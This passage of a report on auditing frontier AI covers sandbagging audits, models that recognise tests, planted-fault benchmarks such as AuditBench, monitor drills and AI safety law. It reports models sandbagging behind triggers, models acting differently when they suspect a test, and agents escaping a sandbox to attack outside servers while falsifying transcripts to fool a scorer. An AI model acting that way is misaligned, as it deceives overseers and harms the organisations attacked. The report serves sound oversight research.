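These results are discouraging for audits in which outsiders can only send queries. But the red team built its models to be hard to catch, much as a dishonest developer might. A model that started sandbagging on its own might reveal its plan in its reasoning or resist the training that worked here. In an easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and accused no harmless models. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

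They advise training away possible sandbagging before measuring an ability, without first trying to prove that the model is sandbagging. This seems sensible for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The auditor needs training access, or the developer has to do the training under supervision. The training may also teach the model something new. Oak's score rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 when it received its trigger, so the post-training score overstated what Oak had been hiding.

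### What auditors can do about it

Auditors can make tests more realistic by removing clues such as invented data or an obstacle that looks planted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this work doesn't last, because a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An auditor who reuses last year's scenarios should at least check how often the new model recognises them as tests.

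Building tests from real use removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations and has different models continue from the same point. When the model needs to run a program, another model simulates the result, using records of the original session. Real conversations are messier and more varied than anything a tester is likely to invent. But the simulated results can contain inconsistencies that reveal the test, and customers may not want an outside auditor to see their conversations, even anonymised ones.

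Reviewing records of real use avoids simulation. In real use, the model usually has no sign that it is being tested, and the consequences are real. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors have to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because records are good evidence about common behaviour but may contain no examples of a rare failure, and they can't show what a model would do in a situation it hasn't encountered. When a safeguard blocks a request, the records also don't show what the model would have done next.

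Suppressing a model's internal awareness that it is being tested can, in principle, show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. The technique requires deep access to the model and is still crude. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, it reduced stated awareness more than unstated awareness, so the model may have kept some suspicion that it no longer stated. When Heidari and colleagues altered internal activity in a similar way, strong changes made one model return empty answers. A change in behaviour after such an intervention could therefore be a side effect of damaging the model.

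The Volkswagen method is probably the best starting point. If a developer claims that its agent respects warnings, an auditor could pick real cases from the records, rebuild them as tests, and compare how the same model behaves in the original cases and in the tests. A large difference would mean the test is unreliable, either because the model recognises it or because the copy is poor. The auditor could then tell the model different things about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, but so far it is measuring its own models with its own records.

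A test can still be useful when its results are known to differ from behaviour in real use. OpenAI found that models which did better in its test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help rank models even though it understated how well they behaved. It would be a poor way to check a claim about a specific rate, such as "the agent respects 95% of warnings".

### When a model mistakes real work for a test

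Mistaking a real system for a simulation may be more dangerous than the reverse, because a model could delete files or attack a computer believing that nobody will be harmed. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, agents broke into real organisations during what was meant to be a test.

Models sometimes mistake ordinary use for a test. In the records that OpenAI's researchers sampled, models stated that they were being tested in between 4.6% and 23.5% of real cases, according to Infobae. The researchers had chosen cases that resembled a safety test, so the rate across all work may be lower. The figures don't show whether the models were more careless when they made this mistake. An auditor could check by comparing those cases with similar ones in which the model didn't mention a test.

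More realistic tests could make the confusion worse. If a model repeatedly meets convincing scenarios in training that turn out to be tests, it may learn that a convincing scenario is probably a test. Developers can't solve this just by making their simulations more realistic.

In written principles that cheema quotes, Anthropic tells its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and calls it prudent to act "as if the consequences may be real". Both mistakes would be much less serious with a model that did this reliably. The 43% score for Mythos 5.2 suggests that Anthropic hasn't achieved this yet, since the score counts conversations in which awareness of a test seemed to shape the model's behaviour.

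## How can an audit programme measure what it misses?

An audit will miss some failures even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Engineers in Gujarat could measure what an auditor missed by repeating the readings, but nobody has a complete list of a classifier's weaknesses to compare with an auditor's findings. An audit programme can still estimate how much it misses, though most ways of doing so need planning before the audit begins.

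### How much does a run of clean results prove?

Suppose an auditor picks n requests at random from those the biology classifier is supposed to block, and the classifier blocks them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the highest rate not ruled out, about 3/n.

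Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. They apply it only when n is above 30, because it is less accurate for small samples. The exact figures are:

| Dangerous requests, all blocked | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
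| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An auditor needs 59 clean results in a row to support the developer's claim of 95%. If the true failure rate is 1%, the auditor needs 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure in those 299 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 20 requests and rewords each one 15 times. If the classifier always treats the 15 versions alike, the 300 trials count as only 20, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 14%.

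*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a best guess, in order to be cautious, may backfire in later decisions. The paper recommends stating what was already known about the risk and combining that with the data. Claiming no prior knowledge isn't enough, because there are several ways to express that mathematically. After 299 clean trials, two common ones give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. An auditor who has seen similar classifiers fail should probably expect a higher rate than either.

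### Attackers don't choose at random

Suppose the classifier fails on one dangerous request in 10,000 because of an unusual phrasing. A random sample of 299 requests has only a 3% chance of including that phrasing. But an attacker who discovers it can use it every time, so the classifier's failure rate against that attacker is close to 100%. The 3/n rule doesn't cover this case because it applies only to requests like those in the sample.

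The rule still partly works if the auditor counts attackers instead of requests. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak. If future attackers have similar skill and put in similar effort, up to 1.6% of them could still succeed, or 160 out of 10,000, and any of them could share the method.

Four private firms also failed to find a qualifying jailbreak in OpenAI's Astra. By the same calculation, four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53% among similar firms. Four clean reports can therefore rule out little, and the 53% is only a rough guide because OpenAI didn't pick the firms at random.

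### Planting known faults

A more direct way to measure an audit's detection rate is to plant faults and count how many the auditors find. Suppose someone outside the audit team plants 20 faults and the auditors find 14. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. If they found 70 out of 100, the interval would run from 60% to 79%. Even auditors who found all 20 might still miss up to 14% of faults in general.

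The result also helps estimate how many real faults remain. If the same auditors found 7 real faults and their detection rate is 70%, there were probably about 10, so they missed about 3. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the total could be from 8 to 15. These estimates assume that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones.

Airports have used planted faults for years. Software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or other prohibited item into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener notices it. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, this is how airports typically measure screeners' detection rates. The pictures also give screeners practice, which they need because real threats are so rare that people get worse at noticing them. Staff who watch AI monitors are likely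 to have the same problem.

Comparing individual screeners takes more care. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results for each person and using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find. Some items are harder to spot than others, and difficulty also depends on the viewing angle, overlapping objects and clutter in the bag. A screener who happened to be shown several knives edge-on could look worse than an equally good colleague.

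An AI developer could do something similar by adding fake records of an agent leaving its sandbox to the records its monitors read. Some of the fake records should be obvious and others subtle. To test auditors, the developer could set up a copy of a product with the classifier turned off, as long as customers can't reach it. Whoever plants the faults has to make sure that none of them creates a real vulnerability.

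Planted pictures test only whether a screener recognises an item on a screen, while the undercover tests at American airports also covered the scanners and the search procedures. Similarly, a monitor could flag every planted record at a company where nobody acts on the alerts.

### Searching AI models for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of planted faults described here for testing AI auditors. It turns the kind of auditing game in which human teams searched for a hidden objective into a repeatable test. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

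Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, because models that admit their behaviour when asked would be too easy to audit.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent repeated each audit 16 times.

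| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that generates many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation, plus records from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Giving an auditor access to more tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. Models with altered internals often claimed to have faults they didn't, and the agent wasted time on those. The agent also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did.

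The models' training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

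These rates can replace the invented ones in the opening section's formula. If someone initially puts the chance of a hidden problem at 30%, a clean report from an auditor with a 58% detection rate lowers that estimate to about 15%. With a 22% detection rate, the estimate falls only to 25%. An auditor facing a new model doesn't know which rate applies, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future models.

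Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The agent also had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. AuditBench is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting the detection rate of a real audit. It also only tests the search for bad behaviour in models, so a classifier or a sandbox would need its own set of planted faults.

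### Comparing two independent teams

An auditor can estimate the number of unseen faults without planting any, by having two teams search separately and counting how many faults both find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 12 faults and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team B found half of team A's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total:

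12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen. These counts are small, so even if the method's assumptions hold, a rough 95% range for the total number of faults is 16 to 25.

The main assumption is that team B is no more likely to find the faults team A found than the ones team A missed. Teams that use the same methods will usually violate it. Suppose there are 30 faults, but 10 of them appear only in languages other than English, and both teams test only in English. Team A could still find 12 faults and team B 10, with 6 in common, because that is the overlap we would expect among the 20 faults they can detect. The estimate would be 4 unseen faults when there are actually 14.

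Teams' findings can also overlap too much because both teams start with the same well-known attacks. If the teams had 8 faults in common instead of 6, the estimated total would fall to 15 and only one fault would seem to be missing. A large overlap lowers the estimate even when it occurs because the teams think alike, not because they have found nearly everything.

Teams with opposite strengths cause the reverse error: they have fewer findings in common, which makes the estimate too high. In AuditBench, the agent using ordinary conversation identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's records, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Two teams that differed like this would probably also find more faults between them, so an auditor should still prefer different teams and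 accept a less accurate estimate.

Planted faults can show whether two teams share blind spots. If each team misses half of the planted faults and their misses are independent, about a quarter of the faults should go undetected by both. If 40% go undetected by both, the teams have similar weaknesses and the estimate of unseen faults is probably too low.

### Drills that go from the alert to the decision

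None of these methods shows whether a company acts on what its monitors find. OpenAI's responders received an accurate alert in June 2026 and let the run continue. To find failures like that, an auditor has to test the staff along with the software.

An auditor could begin a drill, at a time the staff don't know, with a dummy run in which an invented agent appears to cross its assigned boundary. The auditor would record when the monitor raises an alert, when someone reads it, when someone who can stop the run is told, and when the run stops. The time to detection runs from the start of the run to the alert, and the time to escalation runs from the alert until that person is told.

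Recording each step separately matters because an organisation can be fast at one step and slow at another. In its July incident, AISI took about three days to detect the unauthorised activity but no more than an hour to stop it. A drill would produce the same kind of measurements without a real incident.

A drill could also check whether OpenAI meets its new 30-minute targets for notifying staff and for ruling out a false alert. By the calculation above, a year of monthly drills without a failure would not rule out a failure rate as high as 22%.

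The most useful drills would include an alert with a plausible innocent explanation, as in June. Some alerts should actually be harmless, or staff could pass every drill by stopping everything. Staff who expect drills may dismiss a real alert as an exercise, so they should respond fully until someone running the drill tells them it is over.

### What mock attacks on nuclear plants show about notice

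American nuclear plants have had drills like this since 1991. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sends mock attackers to test whether guards can keep them from equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, says that inspectors first study the plant's defences and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. They then design attacks aimed at its possible weaknesses, with help from military special operations staff. The guards' performance was effective in 30 of that year's 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

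But the plants know roughly when to expect the attack. The NRC says it gives notice partly for safety, and a plant also needs a second team of guards to protect the real site during the exercise. In the 1990s, plants got up to 12 months' notice. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, examined reports on 80 exercises and found that at least 45 plants had used the time to add guards, barriers or training beyond their security plans.

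Of the 45 plants that prepared, 10 (22%) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 (54%) of the 35 that kept to their normal plans. The plants chose whether to prepare, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that many of the prepared plants would have lost if they hadn't prepared. An NRC official told GAO that these plants could reduce their security again afterwards.

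The Department of Energy also gave advance notice of similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, but it required the sites to keep any improvements they made to prepare. GAO reports that the department's inspectors returned to check. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a monitor switched on for a drill stays on afterwards.

The NRC later cut the notice to between 8 and 12 weeks. In 2006, GAO found that other clues remained. Attacks typically began soon after the agreed period opened, many people knew the scenarios, and at one plant an employee's gestures during a safety walk may have shown guards where the attackers were heading. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that real attackers would have speed, surprise and violence on their side, and that the exercises tested none of these (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on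 National Security*).

Leaks can spoil a drill even when the date is no secret. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, won all four mock attacks in a test. The site's manager became suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before, and called the results "tainted". Current and former guards also described leaks going back to the mid-1980s, though the inspectors found no documents to confirm this and two employees denied involvement. After a security breach at Y-12 in 2012, inspectors prepared a written test, and the answers reached the guards in advance, according to DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*.

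The manager could recognise a suspiciously good result because he had a prediction to compare it with. Before each drill, an AI auditor could likewise write down how long the staff are likely to take to respond. If a team that usually needs two hours responds in four minutes, someone should ask whether it knew about the drill in advance.

Drills that embarrass the companies they test may also be weakened or cancelled. An official told GAO that the NRC left some of the attackers' expected abilities out of the early exercises because otherwise too many plants would have lost and the programme might have ended. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, and that the NRC cancelled the programme that summer under industry pressure. It reinstated the exercises after staff leaked their objections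 to the press.

In April 2026, the NRC voted to change the exercises again. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading them by 2028 and will instead observe while the plants run their own. The NRC will keep the authority to review and approve the scenarios, and its security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources they did before, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that plants will have a conflict of interest in running their own tests.

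The Y-12 case supports his concern, because the contractor that supplied the guards also helped plan the tests. The NRC's right to approve scenarios offers partial protection, but it wouldn't stop a plant from telling its guards what to expect. An AI developer's staff may have to help run a drill on their own systems, but someone outside the company should set the scenario and the date.

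## What do current laws and commitments require auditors to test?

Most of the main laws on advanced AI require developers to document how they manage risk and to report certain incidents. None requires anything like the mock attacks that the US nuclear regulator requires at nuclear plants. Only Illinois has enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits, which starts in 2028.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover auditors and became law on 9 September 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow much from SB 53. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

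At the US federal level, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) proposes audit requirements for frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues, but it was still only a proposal when they wrote in late November. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

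| Instrument and status | Documents and publication | Outside audit | Test of safeguards | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Public framework and a report on each new model | No | No, but the framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment | To the state, within 15 days |
| California SB 813, criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Approved auditors report yearly on their methods | No | No | No |
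| California AB 1405, register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | Public register; the auditor gives the company a signed report | No, but auditors must register | No | The public can report misconduct by auditors |
| New York RAISE Act, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public framework | No | No | To the state, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public framework and redacted audit reports | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | Probably only if the developer's framework promises one | To the state, within 72 hours |
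| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Technical records, mostly confidential | No, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | Yes, by the developer | To the EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary, published July 2025 | Framework and model reports, with public summaries where necessary | Usually, for the riskiest models | Yes | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
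| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July 2026 | No duty yet | Proposed | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| White House accord, signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | No legal duty | Promised | No legal duty | No legal duty |

The table leaves out access without notice because none of these instruments appears to require it.

### What would an Illinois auditor check?

The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no comparable audit. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers don't need a framework or an audit until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois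 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish a redacted audit report and keep the full one for as long as the model is in use plus five years, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026).

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the auditor's job is to check the developer's compliance. How much the auditor tests will therefore probably depend on what the developer has promised and how specific those promises are. Suppose the developer claims in its framework that the biology classifier from the opening example blocks at least 95% of a written list of dangerous requests. An auditor needs evidence of the block rate to confirm this, and a good one will measure it. If the developer writes only that it "maintains appropriate protections" and reviews them every quarter, the auditor may need to see only the minutes of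 four quarterly reviews.

SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to be vague. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A test that disproved a safety claim could therefore become evidence of a violation, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by claiming less. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

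The same statute requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. A developer that described a very modest approach would seem to comply. The rule on redactions is stronger. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. OpenAI's summer agreement with METR and Redwood offered readers less than this on redactions.

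### California's rules for auditors

Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI. The law doesn't require any. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an approved auditor, or undergo an audit, as a condition of selling a model in California. (The summary at the top of the same page describes an older draft, with a state safety commission that the final law doesn't create.)

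SB 813 requires a state agency to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show their expertise and list the metrics and methods they propose to use. They can take payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition has the same weakness as the one in the evaluators' open letter.

An earlier draft would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Another would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when it caused harm, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, since a weak audit could have given a developer the same protection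 as a strong one. But because the final law also lacks the standards, California will approve auditors without telling them what to test.

From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. Registered auditors can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A previous version would also have stopped them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version lets them seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

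### Why the European rules go further

The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that mentions adversarial testing. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. Developers can carry out these evaluations themselves.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified external evaluators test their riskiest models. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Code as a sign that regulators accept the value of independent assessment. Signatories can skip external testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because specialists are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

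Since August, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, request access to a model through an API or to its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

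No American law in the table gives a regulator a comparable power to test a model. But the Commission doesn't have to use its power, and a developer will usually know about a test in advance, because a formal request for access has to state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission's staff can also test a public chatbot through ordinary accounts.

American developers may also face some government testing, though outsiders can't tell how much. Semafor reports that in August the Trump administration told a handful of companies it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The state laws could also lose force. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order discourages states from regulating AI and aims for a single national policy.

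### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Goyal and colleagues write that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The state reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). But only one of the definition's four parts mentions an evaluation.

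| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | Agents broke into servers, but no account mentions stolen weights or injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but the damage came nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | No |
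| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped the sandbox, and some tried to tamper with records | Arguable |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law exempts an evaluation only if it was designed to bring out "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox, so on a plain reading the exemption doesn't apply.

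OpenAI has better arguments about the rest of that sentence. Exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception. Agents did put false entries in their transcripts, but they did it to fool an automated scorer, which isn't really a safety control. The attempts to tamper with records come closer to what the sentence describes, but the state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

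Goyal and colleagues are probably right about California, though it matters less than they suggest that the agents were in an evaluation. Two parts of the definition don't apply because no one was injured, and a third doesn't apply because the damage was limited. The fourth depends on what counts as deception. California's attorney general is investigating the attack and may disagree.

The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In those categories, the duty begins only after someone is hurt, so it can't give much early warning.

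Suppose instead that developers had to report any model that crosses its assigned boundary. OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June that agents were moving through the research network. California's 15-day deadline would have made the report due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Illinois's 72-hour deadline, described in Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), would have made it due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. But Illinois modelled its law largely on SB 53, so its deadline probably wouldn't have applied to the June events either. For a report to help, a state official would also have had to read it and know what to ask.

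Europe's duty might well have applied. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Stolen credentials and four copied code repositories might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if they exposed personal data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, covers the incident more clearly. It requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

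OpenAI could reply that the Act generally excludes models still in research and testing, and that most of the attacking agents ran on a research prototype. The Code covers incidents over a model's whole life, but it's unclear whether that includes a model that never reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which strengthens the case for a report if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. The Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI at the time for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's report of this doesn't name them.

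The claim that no mandatory report was due is therefore reasonable for California and too broad for Europe.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the test that led to the attack. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't include an outside check on whether the monitoring works.

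### Do audit mandates just buy paperwork?

Illinois has ordered audits before the field has agreed on how to do them, which worries some people who favour outside assessment. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that analysis, also argued in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

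Business groups make much the same argument against mandates. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She said a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The objection could be right even though the Chamber's members presumably don't want to pay for audits. The Frontier Model Forum also calls the field "relatively nascent".

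Gujarat is the best evidence for the critics, because its audits were compulsory and most violations still went unreported.

Supporters of mandates reply that nobody will build the capacity to audit until the law requires audits. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told Mission Local that if the bill had become law, the state could already have started working out how to set up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told the same outlet that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Without audits, states may not know whether developers follow the weaker laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

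Some methods are developing without a mandate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes guidance that OpenAI published in May on trustworthy outside evaluations. The guidance advises evaluators to consider the tools, memory and budget a model is given, as well as the model itself. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has an interest in showing that the field is ready, but the advice is sound because a test of the model alone would have missed the software store that OpenAI's agents used to escape.

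The essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that other high-stakes industries learned the need for independent checks through failures such as Enron's. It uses Enron to argue for rules about auditor independence. The example supports such rules better than it supports an audit mandate alone, because the law already required Enron to have an auditor.

The evidence is mixed on whether weak legal duties lead to stronger ones. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes a progression from SB 53 to the RAISE Act and then to the Illinois audits, which gives the idea some support. The Hugging Face attack can't explain Illinois's stricter rule, because the legislature had passed its bill by 29 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But California moved toward weaker duties when it left SB 1047's audits out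 of SB 53, and SB 813 lost its assessment standards before becoming law.

Some evidence from Gujarat also favors the supporters. Its weak mandate had created dozens of audit firms and a regulator willing to try a better system, and Duflo and colleagues could hardly have run their experiment without them. But by the time of the experiment, the false reporting had gone on for years.

A mandate without agreed methods seems worth having if the published reports show what the auditors did. If a report states how many requests the auditor sent to a classifier and how many the classifier blocked, readers can recognise a weak test and demand a better one, which they couldn't do from a certificate of compliance alone. Illinois auditors may have to decide for themselves what to report, because California's criteria for approving auditors aren't due until the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register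 of auditors could come a year later.

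## How would a developer's audit programme be built to find real gaps?

Current laws mostly leave developers and auditors to decide how to test a safeguard. An audit programme sets out in advance which claims the auditor tests, what counts as a failure, and what the developer must do about one. The example below applies a whole programme to the claim that agents under evaluation cannot reach the internet unnoticed. The developer and its figures are fictional, but the comparisons with OpenAI and other companies are real.

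### Making the claim testable

The claim is too easy to defend as it stands. OpenAI could have made it even in late May 2026, when agents were reaching the internet against the rules, because one of its teams had noticed. The auditor and the developer therefore have to agree on who must notice, what they must understand, and how quickly. A better version might be:

*Whenever an agent in an evaluation exchanges data with a computer outside its assigned test network, except to fetch approved software, a monitor raises an alert within 5 minutes. Within 30 minutes, a person with the authority to stop the run knows that the agent has crossed its boundary.*

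This claim covers every evaluation at any hour, including evaluations of research prototypes. Whether the sandbox contains agents is a separate claim, so a developer whose sandbox repeatedly fails to contain them could still pass this one.

The auditor then lists observations that would refute the claim:

- Network records show a connection from a test machine to an outside computer, with no matching alert.
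- An alert goes off, but nobody who can stop the run hears about it within 30 minutes.
- The person who can stop the run hears only that a hacking test is producing a lot of traffic.
- A run appears on the list of evaluations but has no monitor.
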